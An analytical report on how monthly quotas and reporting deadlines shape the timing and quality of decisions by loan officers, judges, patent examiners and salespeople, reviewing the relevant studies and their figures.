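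A study of confidential records covering most of the American mortgage market reports that applications arrive evenly through the month, while about half of all loans close in the final week. That share is hard to reconcile with the study's daily figures, in which the last day is 80% busier than the first. Even if all seven final days were as busy as the last one, they would account for little more than a third of the month's loans. Both figures show a surge at the end of the month, but its size is uncertain.

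Giacoletti and colleagues also found a case where the deadline seems to have improved decisions. In the first week of the month, lenders were 2.4 percentage points less likely to approve a Black applicant than a white applicant with similar finances and the same recommendation from the automated screening software. By the last week, the gap had closed. It narrowed by 25% to 35% more among officers who had lent less than most of their colleagues the month before, which suggests that pressure on the officers was a cause.

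Loans made to Black borrowers in the last week tended to perform relatively better, which suggests that officers were not simply approving bad applications. A likely reason is that Black applicants more often have to refile paperwork, revise a property valuation or correct a credit record. An officer who needs one more loan has more reason to sort out such problems than one with plenty of time, who may let the application fail. Pressure can therefore lead an officer to work harder on a good application as well as to accept a bad one.

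These results are preliminary. The records give the closing date instead of the approval date, and most of the loan-performance data are from before 2018, when the data on individual officers begin.

### A Chinese state bank

The best evidence on which loans get worse comes from a large state-owned bank in China. *SOEs and Soft Incentive Constraints in State Bank Lending* (Cao, Fisman and colleagues, 2021) uses records of more than 300,000 business loans that the bank's branches made between 1997 and 2010. The bank evaluated branch managers every month, and the total value of lending was a main criterion. Bad loans counted for less, in part because a manager may have moved on or retired by the time a loan failed.

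Cao and colleagues found that lending roughly doubled in the last five days of each month compared with the middle five. Branches were 76% more likely to make a loan on a given day at month-end, and when they did lend, they lent about 20% more. Together, these figures imply an increase of 111% (1.76 × 1.2 = 2.11). Elsewhere in the paper they put the increase at 92%, which is also the figure in *Why Do China's Banks Lend to Failing SOEs?*, a summary of the published article by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI).

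Some of the month-end increase consisted of loans that branches would otherwise have made early the next month. Branches lent less than usual in the first five days of that month, but the shortfall was only about a third of the size of the increase, so they would apparently not have made most of the additional loans a few days later.

The bank later classified month-end loans as bad at a rate 1.1 percentage points, or nearly 8%, higher than mid-month loans. The average rate was 14.8%. This gap understates how poor the additional loans were, because the month-end total includes loans the branch would have made anyway. If those ordinary loans went bad at the usual rate and total lending doubled, about 17% of the additional loans must have gone bad.

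As Cao and colleagues revised their work, their estimate of the increase in bad loans shrank, while their estimate of the increase in lending barely changed. *Target setting and Allocative Inefficiency in Lending*, an early version that covered two banks, reported a 95% increase in lending and a 2.1-point increase in bad loans. The October 2018 revision reported 92% and 1.6 points. The estimated effect on loan quality evidently depends on which banks and loans they include, so the 1.1-point figure is approximate.

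Nearly all the decline in quality came from loans to state-owned enterprises. Their bad-loan rate rose by 1.7 percentage points at month-end, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.24 points for private firms. Lending to private firms rose by a similar proportion without a noticeable drop in quality, so managers probably worked harder to find those additional borrowers.

The managers seem to have lowered their standards where a bad loan would do them the least harm. Over a third of the bank's loans to state-owned firms went to firms that had defaulted before, compared with about 6% of its loans to private firms. The government was likely to back a state-owned borrower, and superiors were unlikely to blame a manager for its default. Managers also couldn't charge riskier borrowers more, because until 2006 the interest rate depended only on the length of the loan, and afterwards branches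 still couldn't set it.

Pressure from officials to support state-owned firms could explain why the bank lent to them, but not why the worst loans came at the end of the month. That timing suggests the target was the cause. China's banking regulator told banks in June 2009 to stop month-end lending drives and gradually abolish quotas, but the Chinese press was still reporting them in 2012.

Cao and colleagues estimate that the month-end loans to state-owned firms lower productivity across the Chinese economy by 2.5%. According to SCCEI, this estimate rests on an assumption that quotas raised lending to those firms by about 50%. The month-end surge alone doesn't raise lending that much, since doubling lending on five days out of 30 adds only about a sixth to the month's total. The productivity figure is therefore much less certain than the loan records behind it.

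Monthly targets may not always lead to worse loans. A bankruptcy law that took effect in June 2007 aimed to limit bailouts of state-owned firms. Afterward, branches still lent more at month-end, but the month-end rise in bad loans disappeared. Managers may have become more careful once failing borrowers could no longer count on a rescue. Cao and colleagues warn that the later loans had also had less time to go bad, although they excluded loans made after 2008 to reduce this problem.

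## Reporting dates: judges and other adjudicators who close cases before the count

Federal trial judges in the United States decide unusually many motions at the end of March and September, just before the courts publish a list of each judge's overdue work. A long list carries no legal penalty. Croatian judges, who can lose their posts if they repeatedly fall far short of an annual quota, close about twice as many cases on the last day of a month as on an average day. Some evidence from both countries suggests that the hurried rulings are slightly worse.

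### A snapshot twice a year

A motion is a request for a ruling. Researchers have concentrated on motions for summary judgment, which ask the judge to decide a case without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. Until the judge rules, both sides may keep paying lawyers to prepare for a trial that may never happen.

In the late 1980s Joe Biden, who then chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the Brookings Institution for a report on delay in civil cases. Its task force proposed quarterly reports on motions each judge had left undecided for more than 30, 60 and 90 days. Congress adopted a less strict version in the Civil Justice Reform Act of 1990. Twice a year, the courts' Administrative Office publishes a report that lawyers call the Six-Month List. It shows each judge's civil motions pending for more than six months and civil cases more than three years old.

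Petkun (2021), in *Nudges for Judges*, describes each edition of the List as a snapshot taken on 31 March or 30 September. A motion stays off that edition if the judge rules before the date, however long it has waited. The List therefore works like a time limit on each case that the courts check only twice a year. It doesn't require judges to make any number of decisions, so it isn't strictly a periodic quota, but it gives them a similar reason to hurry before a fixed date.

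Federal district judges have life tenure and protected salaries, which makes the List a good test of publicity as an incentive, though an imperfect one because other incentives remain. In March 2017 the chief judge of a Mississippi court temporarily stopped assigning new civil cases to a colleague, citing more than fifty motions that were at least six months old. Magistrate judges, who assist the district judges, need reappointment every eight years. District judges may also hope for a seat on a higher court, and in Petkun's model their chance of promotion falls when a motion appears on the List. He found that younger judges, who have more of their careers ahead of them, were among the most responsive, which fits that idea. Women and judges from minorities also responded more than average.

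The publicity has limited reach. Several lawyers interviewed for Colorado Politics' *6 months or more* didn't know that figures for individual judges existed. Other judges may be the audience that matters. Jeremy Fogel, a retired federal judge from California, said he watched his list closely because a long one could make people doubt his skill, even if he knew he was doing his best.

### Two motions filed two days apart

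The day a lawyer files a motion affects how long the judge has before it can appear on the List. The courts start counting 30 days after filing, so a motion has to be at least 214 days old on the snapshot date to be listed. In a review of an early draft of the main study of the List, written for the legal site Jotwell, Thomas (2018) compares a motion filed on 29 August 2011 with one filed on 31 August.

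| | First motion | Second motion |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 August 2011 | 31 August 2011 |
| Age on 31 March 2012 | 215 days | 213 days |
| First List on which it can appear | 31 March 2012 | 30 September 2012 |
| Age on that date | 215 days | 396 days |

Because the motions were filed two days apart, the judge has about seven months to decide the first and thirteen to decide the second.

All other filing dates give a time between these extremes, and the average is about ten months. N. Reid Neureiter, a magistrate judge in Colorado, pointed out at a legal event that a motion filed in May can't be reported until the following March. He suggested that a law clerk might well take that as permission to leave it alone.

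Because the cut-off is arbitrary, motions filed on 29 August should be about as difficult, on average, as those filed on 31 August. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups and largely avoid the selection problem that affects comparisons of decision dates.

### How much time the List saves

*The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability* (de Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman, 2020) draws on the records of all federal civil cases from 1980 to 2017 and a hand-coded sample of 758 summary judgment motions filed in August and September 2011. Judges closed substantially more cases, and decided more motions, in the week before each reporting date. One judge told the researchers that nobody liked being on this "report of shame".

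The rule about three-year-old cases did not change how fast cases closed, according to the draft that Jotwell reviewed. The researchers attribute this to judges already closing most cases within three years. In the published article, De Figueiredo and colleagues report that the rule about motions did shorten the average time a motion took, by 10 to 30 days, compared with 10 to 40 in the draft.

The List delayed some motions, mainly those for which the next snapshot was least pressing. A judge trying to clear her March motions has a reason to set aside any that can't appear until September. Missing a date also causes delay, because once a motion has appeared on the List, leaving it for another month doesn't embarrass the judge further until the next snapshot. In the draft, about 20% of the August motions that judges failed to decide before the March List then waited until three weeks before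 the September one.

This makes the saving harder to interpret. Suppose that without the List a judge would take 200 days to decide each of the two August motions. With the List, she decides the first after 190 days and the second after 210. Comparing the two shows a gain of 20 days, although the average is still 200 days.

Petkun's much larger study covers about 476,000 summary judgment motions filed from 2005 to 2014, of which about 250,000 have a known ruling date. He compared motions filed shortly before and shortly after each cut-off. A later version, *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance* (2025), reports in an appendix that an extra six months before a motion could appear on the List delayed the ruling by about 0.8 months, when the average motion took 5.4 months. He found no comparable delay when he tested false cut-offs a month or two from the real ones. The share of prisoners'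 cases was about 2 percentage points lower just after the cut-off, but Petkun adjusted for the type of case.

In the published article, *Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance*, Petkun (2026) puts the gap between the most and least exposed motions at about 14%. He estimates that the List reduces total waiting time by only about 4%, or roughly a week per motion. The average ruling comes at 5.4 months, before a motion could appear on any List, so the deadline matters mainly for slow motions.

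To get the 4% figure, Petkun estimated how long judges would take if the List didn't exist. He used motions with almost the maximum time available, at least 390 days, and treated a deadline that far away as nearly the same as none. He then smoothed out the spike in rulings around the deadline, assuming that the List had altered only rulings made between 375 and 485 days after filing. If judges use a distant deadline as an excuse to leave a motion for months, these motions are slower than they would be without the List, and the true time saving is less than 4%. Petkun also found that later delays in the same cases cancelled part of the initial saving.

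### Whether the hurried rulings are worse

A judge who rules on 30 March to stay off the List gives up the chance to improve her order. Unlike a patent examiner's first rejection, a ruling on a motion is usually the judge's last decision on it. In Petkun's model, a judge may issue the order as it stands or keep working on it and accept a listing. If being listed would embarrass her enough, she issues the order, and her total effort on it stays the same or falls.

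He adds a second reason to expect worse rulings. A judge's speed is easy to see, but finding out whether she ruled correctly takes an appeal, and appeals are expensive and sometimes wrong. If care takes time, rewarding speed encourages judges to be less careful.

Nancy Gertner, a former federal judge, suggested the Cornell study out of a similar worry. She feared that the List led judges to dismiss cases they would otherwise have kept. According to Jotwell, the 2018 draft reported that eligible cases decided near the List date were 18% more likely to favour defendants, and that cases closed in the weeks of the List were 40% more likely to be sent back by an appeals court for further work. Both figures are relative increases, not percentage points. In the abstract of the published article, De Figueiredo and colleagues report only suggestive evidence that judges may be making more errors.

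The 40% figure is subject to the selection problem because it compares cases by closing date. Judges presumably resolve simple motions long before the deadline, so the motions left for the week of the List include more difficult ones than usual.

Petkun reproduced the finding about defendants with a simple regression on his own data, but it didn't hold up when he compared motions on either side of the cut-off. In the 2025 appendix, an extra six months changed the shares of motions granted, denied and appealed by only one or two percentage points, which could be chance.

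Among appealed rulings, however, the share upheld was about 3 to 4 percentage points higher for those that had the extra time. There was no such difference at the false cut-off dates. The difference at the real cut-off disappeared when Petkun looked only at motions filed within a week of it, though that sample is small. In 2021 he called the evidence on quality mixed, while in the 2026 article he reports that appeals courts were more likely to reverse the more exposed matters.

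A small loss of quality seems likely on this evidence, though the evidence would be more convincing if it covered more rulings. In an earlier appendix to *Nudges for Judges*, only 27% of the defendants' motions led to an appeal, and nobody checks most of the rest. Parties also choose whether to appeal, and a loser who has run out of money may accept a bad ruling.

### Similar win rates

An analysis of court records by the company Docket Alarm seems to contradict the worry about quality. Law Street Media's *The Two Days of the Year* reports large spikes in summary judgment rulings on 31 March and 30 September, but little change in how judges ruled. Judges granted 53% of the motions analysed and denied 32% in the five months after March 2022, compared with 52% and 29% in September 2022, the last month before the count.

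The win rate can stay the same even when errors increase a lot, if hurried judges make mistakes in both directions. Suppose that 53 out of 100 motions deserve to succeed. A careful judge wrongly grants two and wrongly denies two, so she grants 53. A hurried judge wrongly grants ten and wrongly denies ten, so she also grants 53, despite making five times as many errors.

The comparison also uses whole months, although the spike is on one day. If the rulings of 30 September were unusual, three weeks of ordinary September rulings would dilute the difference. The motions may also differ, for example if judges had already dealt with the easy ones by August. The figures are also slightly less stable than they look, because the share of motions that judges neither granted nor denied outright rose from 15% to 19%. That group probably includes motions granted in part, which might be sensible compromises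 or a quick way to dispose of a motion.

The Docket Alarm figures are good evidence that judges facing the deadline don't simply grant whatever is on their desks. But they don't rule out other effects on rulings. In Petkun's results, the share of rulings upheld on appeal changed while the share of motions granted barely did.

### Thinning the list

Judges and their clerks started scheduling their work around the reporting dates soon after the law took effect. In 1992 the *Washington Post* quoted a lawyer whose three long-pending cases, in three different courts, all ended on the day before the data were due.

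Jamie Hubbard, a Denver lawyer who once clerked for a federal judge, told Colorado Politics that judges and clerks actively manage the six-month list. Her chambers didn't work 18-hour days to get it to zero, she said, but it was an important measure. In her experience, judges who usually have few overdue motions are likely to rule on a motion before the cut-off, while some other judges have 50 on their lists. The number of three-year-old cases is harder to manage because it depends more on the parties.

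Petkun notes that the rules also allow a judge to refer a motion to a magistrate judge without deciding it. The magistrate judge then has another six months and a 30-day grace period. If the magistrate judge also runs out of time, the motion appears on both judges' lists.

The entries aren't always reliable. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s federal trial judges keep backlogs steady, but data show discrepancies* compared the List of March 2025 with court records. One senior judge's entry showed two overdue motions in a case that had five, so his total should have been 18 instead of 15. He replied that he has no direct part in collecting the data. Another judge had attributed a delay to his referral of the motion to a magistrate judge, but the docket showed no referral. These may be clerical mistakes, but they matter because the system relies entirely on publicity and apparently nobody had caught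 them before a reporter did.

Some long delays aren't the judge's fault. Colorado Politics' *Federal judges' backlog holds steady on Colorado's district court* (2025) describes a December 2022 motion that the judge couldn't rule on because a related order was under appeal. Judges can give a reason for each overdue motion, such as the complexity of the case, but they gave none for many of the Colorado entries for March 2023.

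The number of overdue motions in Colorado fell from 272 in March 2023 to 71 in March 2025. The List explains little of this decline, since it had already existed for more than thirty years when the backlog stood at 272. One judge had 151 of those motions, the fourth-highest total among more than 1,200 federal trial judges. The court then got more judges. Colorado Politics (2024) reports that the newest one took over some existing cases from each of his colleagues. In a lawsuit against a Colorado town, another new judge inherited a motion that had waited nearly two years and decided it in two months.

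Publicity probably does little to motivate a judge who is already far behind. A judge with two overdue motions can get off the list by deciding both, but one with 151 would still have an embarrassing number left after a month of hard work. Lawyers thought better of the Colorado judge than you would expect from his numbers. One called his opinions thoughtful and well reasoned and complained only about the wait.

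### Whether to abolish it

De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman want Congress to abolish the List. They conclude that the administrative cost, the risk of errors and the longer wait for motions whose dates are far off outweigh the time saved on an average motion. They add that Congress acted on anecdotes about slow judges, and that economic theory suggests rewarding judges for speed is probably a mistake. Because the courts can't drop a report that Congress requires, they suggest that in the meantime the courts also publish each judge's average or median time per case or motion, so that a judge would gain less from beating one particular date.

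But litigants have good reasons to want faster rulings. The mother of a bullied middle-school pupil in Aspen sued his school district for failing to accommodate his disability. The district's motion to dismiss was ready for a decision, but the judge didn't act on it, and the judge who took over the case eventually denied it. The family's lawyer said he has had plenty of clients give up because the child had moved on to another stage of life by the time a court could help. A parent in that position might well prefer a quick ruling with a slightly higher chance of error.

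Petkun would redesign the List instead of abolishing it, giving motions more uniform deadlines and removing the incentive to cut corners. His results don't make a strong case for either side. The List saves only about a week per motion, and the damage to quality is also small, as far as anyone can tell. Its clearest defect, as the two August motions illustrate, is that it speeds up some litigants' cases and delays others' solely because of the filing date.

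### Croatian judges and the monthly check

Each year Croatia's justice ministry assigns points to every type of case and tells judges how many points to earn. A civil judge in a municipal court must earn the equivalent of about 165 standard cases a year, or roughly 14 a month. The president of each court reviews progress monthly and sends a written warning to anyone who falls behind. A judge who repeatedly earns less than 80% of the target can lose her job, while exceeding the target helps with promotion.

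The working paper *Deadlines, Judicial Decisions, and Firm Outcomes*, by Chen and Nagarathinam, examines about 4.1 million civil and commercial cases that Croatian courts decided from 2010 to 2016. Closures rise slowly through the first three weeks of the month. Judges close about 60% more cases on the second-to-last day than on an average day, and about twice as many on the last day. The pattern appears in every year and at each main level of court. In a month with 21 working days, nearly a tenth of closures would therefore fall on the last day. Patent examiners, by comparison, issue almost half of their first decisions on the last day of a fortnight.

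Like the examiners, Croatian judges always have something they can finish. Their backlog includes many cases that need only a final revision or a written opinion, so a judge who is short of points can close a few quickly before the review.

To judge quality, Chen and Nagarathinam compared how often parties appealed decisions made in the last ten days of a month and those made earlier. Parties were about 9% more likely to appeal the later decisions. The base rate is only about 4.3%, so the increase is about 0.4 percentage points, or 400 more appeals per 100,000 decisions. The estimate barely changed after adjusting for month, weekday and year, and it held when they compared each judge's late decisions with the same judge's earlier ones.

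An appeal shows that a party was unhappy enough to pay for another hearing. It doesn't show that the judge was wrong, and the paper has no figures on how many of these appeals succeeded. Chen and Nagarathinam argue that judges' choice of which cases to close at the deadline should, if anything, hide the effect, because judges who want to increase their count would save easy cases for then, and losers rarely appeal those. But Croatian judges earn points, and a contested trial earns many more than a routine enforcement order. A judge who is well short on the 29th may prefer to finish one large case, which the loser is more likely to appeal. Comparing only cases of the same type would remove much of this problem, though not differences within a type.

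The main evidence offered for haste is that judges issued late-month decisions sooner after the final hearing. Hurried work would produce this pattern, but so would a deadline that led judges to issue finished drafts they would otherwise have held for another week.

Chen and Nagarathinam linked cases to the accounts of about 248,000 defendant firms and found that firms with a month-end ruling later had profits about a third lower than firms with an earlier one. The estimates imply that average profits, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose substantially after early rulings and stayed almost flat after month-end ones, so the gap doesn't mean that month-end firms lost a third of their previous profits.

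The size of the gap is also hard to believe. The average includes firms that won their cases and firms with trivial sums in dispute, and it seems unlikely that a judgment dated the 28th instead of the 12th would make so much difference to all of them. Part of the explanation may be that the researchers measured profit as the logarithm of profit plus one. On this scale, a firm that goes from zero to 10,000 counts about 13 times as much as one that doubles its profit from 10,000 to 20,000, so a modest difference in how many firms moved into or out of profit could produce a gap of this size. The researchers did check that the two groups' profits weren't already diverging in the year before the ruling, which makes it less likely that the firms simply had different prospects. The surge in closures and the small rise in appeals are much better established than the effect on profits.

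## Changing the target: rewards for each day saved, shorter periods and smoothing

In 2011 the US patent office kept its two-week quota but began rewarding examiners for finishing decisions sooner, and the share of first decisions completed on the last day fell by about half. Other employers have tried shorter quota periods, reminders and small early prizes. Nobody has yet tested the proposals to spread out drug approvals or to review some of them twice.

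### Rewards without a threshold

A quota motivates people most when they are close to meeting it. Suppose a salesperson earns a bonus for ten orders a month. If she has two on the 29th, she has little reason to look for a third, and once she has ten she has no reason to look for an eleventh. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom made the general argument in 1987, using a model in which a worker watches her results accumulate and can change her effort at any time. Under certain assumptions about her attitude to risk, the best pay scheme is a fixed sum plus the same amount for every unit of output, because she then has the same reason to work however the period has gone. Chung and Narayandas (2016), in *The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance*, describe this argument as the main academic objection to sales quotas.

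The worker in that model doesn't procrastinate, so the argument needs extending to cover delay. Frakes and Wasserman give the example of an examiner who could finish a first decision on 1 April, when her fortnight ends on 12 April. Under the quota alone, she loses nothing by waiting 11 days. If she also lost an amount *c* for each day she waited, the delay would lose her 11*c*.

Such a reward can also counter present bias, but it has to be fairly large. For the earlier examiner with a present-bias factor of 0.6, writing a decision on Monday felt like 10 units of discomfort and writing it on Tuesday like only 7.2. Suppose each day of delay also takes *r* units off her end-of-quarter bonus. That loss is in the future too, so it feels like only 0.6*r*. She starts on Monday if 7.2 + 0.6*r* is more than 10, which requires *r* to be above about 4.7, or nearly half the discomfort of writing the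 decision on Monday.

The argument for letting reviewers schedule their own work is that they usually know better than their managers how to arrange it, for example by grouping similar applications. Frakes and Wasserman also warn that constant time pressure may cause stress and lower the quality of every decision, including those made far from a deadline. An employer could therefore remove the end-of-period rush and still end up with worse work.

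### What the patent office changed

The 2011 reform was the office's largest change to examiners' appraisals in nearly 25 years. Examiners still had to meet the quota, but 20% of the appraisal score now depended on "docket management", which the office measured by the average number of days an examiner took to make each decision. An examiner who reached one of several targets earned a quarterly bonus of 0.25–0.75% of salary, and a further 0.5–1% if she met the targets consistently for four quarters. Assuming these are shares of annual salary, the most she could earn in bonuses was 4% a year, or $5,600 on a salary of $140,000.

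This incentive was only roughly continuous, because the bonuses had thresholds of their own. If an examiner makes 50 decisions in a quarter, saving a day on one of them lowers her average by a fiftieth of a day, which changes her bonus only if it takes her past a target. Because the targets were based on an average, she could also keep a puzzling application for ten extra days and make up for it by finishing others sooner.

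The bonus for any single decision was small. If an examiner on $140,000 has to cut 50 decisions by an average of five days each to earn the highest quarterly bonus, $1,050, each day she saves on a decision is worth about $4. That would hardly persuade a strongly present-biased person to start a 12-hour job early, but it might be enough for an examiner who was holding back finished work, because submitting it sooner takes her almost no effort. The appraisal score may have mattered more than the bonus, since it affects promotion.

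### Before and after

Frakes and Wasserman concentrate on senior examiners, who sign off their own decisions. Between 2005 and 2010, these examiners completed 40–48% of first decisions on the last day of the fortnight. The share fell to about 26% in 2011 and was in the low twenties from then until 2015, when the analysis ends. The office agreed the new measure with the examiners' union in October 2010 but did not introduce it until about April 2011. Most of the fall came in May and June.

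| Senior examiners' first decisions | 2008–2010 | 2012–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed on the last day | 41.5% | 21.4% |
| Allowed, when completed on the last day | 5.0% | 18.1% |
| Allowed, when completed on other days | 23.4% | 18.2% |
| Days from first decision to final outcome, last day | 333 | 262 |
| Days from first decision to final outcome, other days | 252 | 240 |

After the reform, the last-day gap in allowances disappeared. Frakes and Wasserman found that the allowance rate had previously fallen almost steadily over the first 13 days of the fortnight and then dropped sharply on the last. Afterwards, it varied by only 0.2 percentage points. The last-day gap in the time applications took to reach a final outcome shrank from 81 days to 22.

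The dates evened out less than the decisions did. A last-day share of 21% is still about twice the 10% that an even spread over ten working days would give, and a chart in NBER's research summary *Deadline Effects on Productivity* (2024) still shows prominent spikes every two weeks after the change. Some decisions moved only to the Friday, Saturday or Sunday before the Monday deadline. For an examiner who used to finish on Monday night and now finishes on Sunday night, the drop in the last-day share exaggerates the improvement.

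The allowance rate rose for last-day decisions and fell for decisions on other days until the two met. This complicates the explanation that examiners had simply stopped issuing shotgun rejections, the weak first rejections they used to buy time. If those rejections had been the only problem, the last-day rate should have risen to about 23% while the rate on other days stayed the same. The overall rate would then have risen by nearly 8 percentage points. It actually rose by 2.4 points, from 15.8% to 18.2%, because allowances on other days became less common.

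One possible reason is sorting, since both rates would move towards the average if examiners stopped saving close calls for the end. Frakes and Wasserman found that, before the reform, applications with narrower claims tended to come earlier in the fortnight. But adjusting for the number and length of claims barely changed the pattern, so they conclude that sorting explains only a small part of it. Claim length is a crude measure of how close a call is, so sorting may have mattered more than they think. The office's general willingness to grant patents may also have changed between the two periods, so we can't tell from the 2.4-point rise how many weak rejections the reform prevented.

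### Senior and junior examiners

A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the reform's effect from that of anything else that made examinations faster in those years. Frakes and Wasserman therefore compared senior examiners, at federal pay grade 14, with junior ones at grade 11 and below. A junior examiner gets credit only when a supervisor approves her decision, so she can't fully control when she gets it and has less to gain from finishing early. If the reform caused the improvement, senior examiners should have improved more.

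The comparison leaves out grades 12 and 13. They also needed a supervisor's approval, but under the reform their docket scores began to count work from the day they finished it, so their position changed in two ways at once.

Starting in 2011, examination times fell more for senior examiners than for junior ones, though the two groups had followed similar trends before then. Senior examiners' first-round allowance rate also rose relative to juniors'. These estimates adjust for each examiner's experience and art unit. The time savings and the rise in allowances were larger in units that, before the reform, had left more work to the last day, as one would expect if the reform worked by reducing the rush.

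Because the new score applied to junior examiners too, this comparison can show the direction of the effect but not its full size. It could also exaggerate the benefit, because senior examiners approve some of the juniors' work and the office gave them no new reward for doing so quickly. If they hurried their own cases and let the juniors' drafts wait, junior examiners would look slower and the gap between the groups would widen. Frakes and Wasserman accept that slower approvals could have affected the dates of juniors' decisions, though the reform did not change the approval rules.

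They also checked whether the added pressure drove people out and found no fall in the number of senior examiners relative to juniors. This is somewhat reassuring about stress, but unhappy examiners may stay because the job is secure and well paid.

### The European comparison

To test whether faster decisions were less accurate, Frakes and Wasserman compared American decisions with the European Patent Office's decisions on the same inventions. They counted an error when one office granted a patent and the other refused it. European examiners work in teams, earn more and have more time per application, so their decisions are a reasonable substitute for expert second opinions, which would be far too expensive to commission for hundreds of thousands of applications.

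The two offices disagreed on 32.4% of senior examiners' applications in 2008–2010 and on 28.8% in 2012–2014. Both before and after the reform, disagreement didn't depend on the day of the first decision. In a sample of about 407,000 applications, it also didn't rise for senior examiners relative to junior ones after the reform.

A disagreement rate of around 30% presumably includes many cases in which the American examiner was right, and these cases make real changes in American errors harder to see. Suppose the European office reaches the wrong answer in a random 20% of cases. If American examiners err 10% of the time, the offices will disagree on 26% of applications. If the American error rate rises to 15%, they will disagree on 29%. American errors would have increased by half, but the disagreement rate would have risen by only 3 points.

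The check also covers only whether each office granted a patent. If both offices granted one, but a hurried American examiner allowed much broader claims, the comparison would show no error. It leaves out the two-thirds of applications without a European counterpart. Because it compares senior examiners with junior ones, it would not detect harm that constant time pressure did equally to both. The fall in the raw disagreement rate makes a large harm of that kind unlikely, but the check could have missed a small loss of accuracy.

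### Changes to quality review at the same time

The patent office also changed its quality checks in October 2010, when a central quality-assurance unit began to explicitly assess initial searches and first decisions in its reviews of a random sample of examiners' work. Examiners might have improved their first decisions for that reason.

Frakes and Wasserman reply that the office may not use these reviews to rate individual examiners, so the reviews gave examiners little personal reason to change. The spikes also shrank in spring 2011, about six months after the new reviews began, and shrank most for senior examiners, whom the reviews didn't single out.

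The first of these replies doesn't cover a second change. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (2015) reports that in fiscal year 2011 the patent office also revised how it measured the quality of each examiner's own work in annual appraisals. That change could affect an individual's rating and may have contributed to the disappearance of weak rejections, but a quality score gives an examiner no obvious reason to submit work on the 5th instead of the 12th. The fall in last-day completions is therefore the part of the result that one can most confidently attribute to the new reward for speed.

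The study is still a working paper. Wasserman's CV at the University of Texas School of Law lists it as "revise and resubmit" at the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, meaning the journal has asked for changes before deciding whether to publish it.

### Whether the effect lasted

In July 2013, two years after the reform, a patent office memorandum to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General still recommended better oversight of end-loading, though some of the behaviour that prompted it may have predated the reform. Evidence after 2015 is thinner. Crouch's counts for 2022 to 2024 show that office actions still peaked every two weeks. His counts cover every type of action and examiners of all grades, so they can't show whether senior examiners' last-day share has risen above the 21% of 2012–2014.

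*Examiners Who Procrastinate the Most* (2021), by Juristat, a company that sells data on examiners to patent lawyers, measures clustering at the end of the quarter. It calculates the share of an examiner's office actions that fall in the last three weeks of a 13-week quarter and subtracts 3/13, or 23%. Of more than 8,270 examiners with enough work between 2017 and 2020, over 56% had an excess of one percentage point or less, and about 7% had an excess of at least ten. These figures suggest that only a minority of examiners still clustered their work heavily at the end of the quarter. But they come from a marketing article, and a three-week window can't reveal a rush on the last day of each fortnight.

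The office has since weakened the incentive it strengthened in 2011. According to the USPTO slides, docket management fell from 30% of the appraisal in fiscal year 2025 to 10% in October 2025, half its original weight of 20%. Production and quality each rose from 30% to 40%. Examiners now gain less from speed on each case and lose more by missing their quotas. If the 2011 reform worked as Frakes and Wasserman believe, last-day completions should therefore start to rise again.

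Other parts of the new plan discourage a rush. The office judges examiners partly on whether they submit work regularly. They must also examine their oldest case every fortnight, which limits how long they can put off a case they dislike. The office has cut the work available to each examiner from about three months' worth to two.

The new plan will also make any return of the rush harder to measure. Supervisors must now briefly review every first decision by a senior examiner before the office sends it out, so its date may depend on the supervisor as well as the examiner. Frakes and Wasserman relied on senior examiners having full control over these dates, and a researcher repeating their study on 2026 data may not be able to assume that.

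Early reports concern output and quality more than timing. Patently-O (2025), citing conversations with examiners, reported that the higher production standard came with lower bonuses, shortly after examiners lost their union rights. Some examiners told Robertson (2025), in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow*, that patent quality would slip. The pressure for output is likely to continue. Squires (2026), the office's director, said in March testimony that the backlog of unexamined applications had fallen from almost 838,000 in January 2025 to 788,229 by the end of fiscal 2025, and that the target for the end of fiscal 2026 was about 688,000.

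*What the Fiscal Year 2026 (FY26) Examiner Performance Appraisal Plan (PAP) Means* (Datta and Shinbashi, 2026) uses Juristat's data to compare outcomes before and after the change. The share of concluded applications that ended in a patent fell from 81.9% to 78.5%. In December 2025, the end of a fiscal quarter, it was 8 to 9 percentage points below the earlier average. Datta and Shinbashi suggest that examiners closing pending applications before the quarter ended may explain part of the dip. But an application that ended in December usually had its first decision long before, so the dip is weak evidence of whether examiners have gone back to rushing first decisions.

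### Shorter periods

An employer can also keep the quota and shorten the period, so that nobody can put work off for long. Chung and Narayandas tested this with a Swedish chain of 94 electronics shops that employed about 350 salespeople. Each salesperson's commission depended on their average sales per hour over a month. The rate rose in steps to 2% for those who sold at least $250 an hour. On 1 May 2015 the chain began to calculate the average over each day instead of each month and left everything else unchanged. Five shops with 26 salespeople stayed on the monthly plan for comparison.

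Sales per hour rose by 10% in the shops that switched, from $149.06 in April to $163.96 in May, and by 9% in the shops that didn't, so the raw difference was only about one percentage point. Roberto (2017), in *What's the Best Incentive Compensation Strategy for Salespeople?*, cites a larger estimate of 4.9% overall, with the strongest gains among the weakest quarter of salespeople. Both estimates depend on a small comparison group and a single month, so the average gain is uncertain.

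The daily plan mainly helped weaker salespeople. Under the monthly plan, they tended to give up late in the month if the target was out of reach, but with daily targets they could start again every morning. Stronger salespeople sometimes gave up for the rest of the day after a slow start under the daily plan, which they had no reason to do when the day's sales still counted towards the month.

Returns fell slightly in the shops with daily quotas, from 6.5% to 6.2% of sales, and rose from 5.2% to 5.4% in the others, although management had worried that staff would push customers into purchases they would later return. The harm came from salespeople moving towards cheap items that were quick to sell and away from expensive ones with higher margins. *The Effects of Quota Frequency*, the version published in 2020 with a third author, Dongkyu Chang, reports that profit fell overall.

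A reviewer on a daily quota might similarly choose whatever she could finish by evening. Daily quotas would barely work for patent examiners, since a first decision can take 12 hours of work. They suit jobs with many small decisions better.

Shorter periods also leave less time for good luck to cancel out bad. The police officer who has a 20% chance of an arrest on each shift when she looks hard will miss a target of four arrests in about 41% of 20-shift months. If she instead owes one arrest every five shifts, she will miss at least one target in about 80% of months, although the total demand is the same. Quotas that officers can't reliably meet through honest effort encourage them to make poor arrests.

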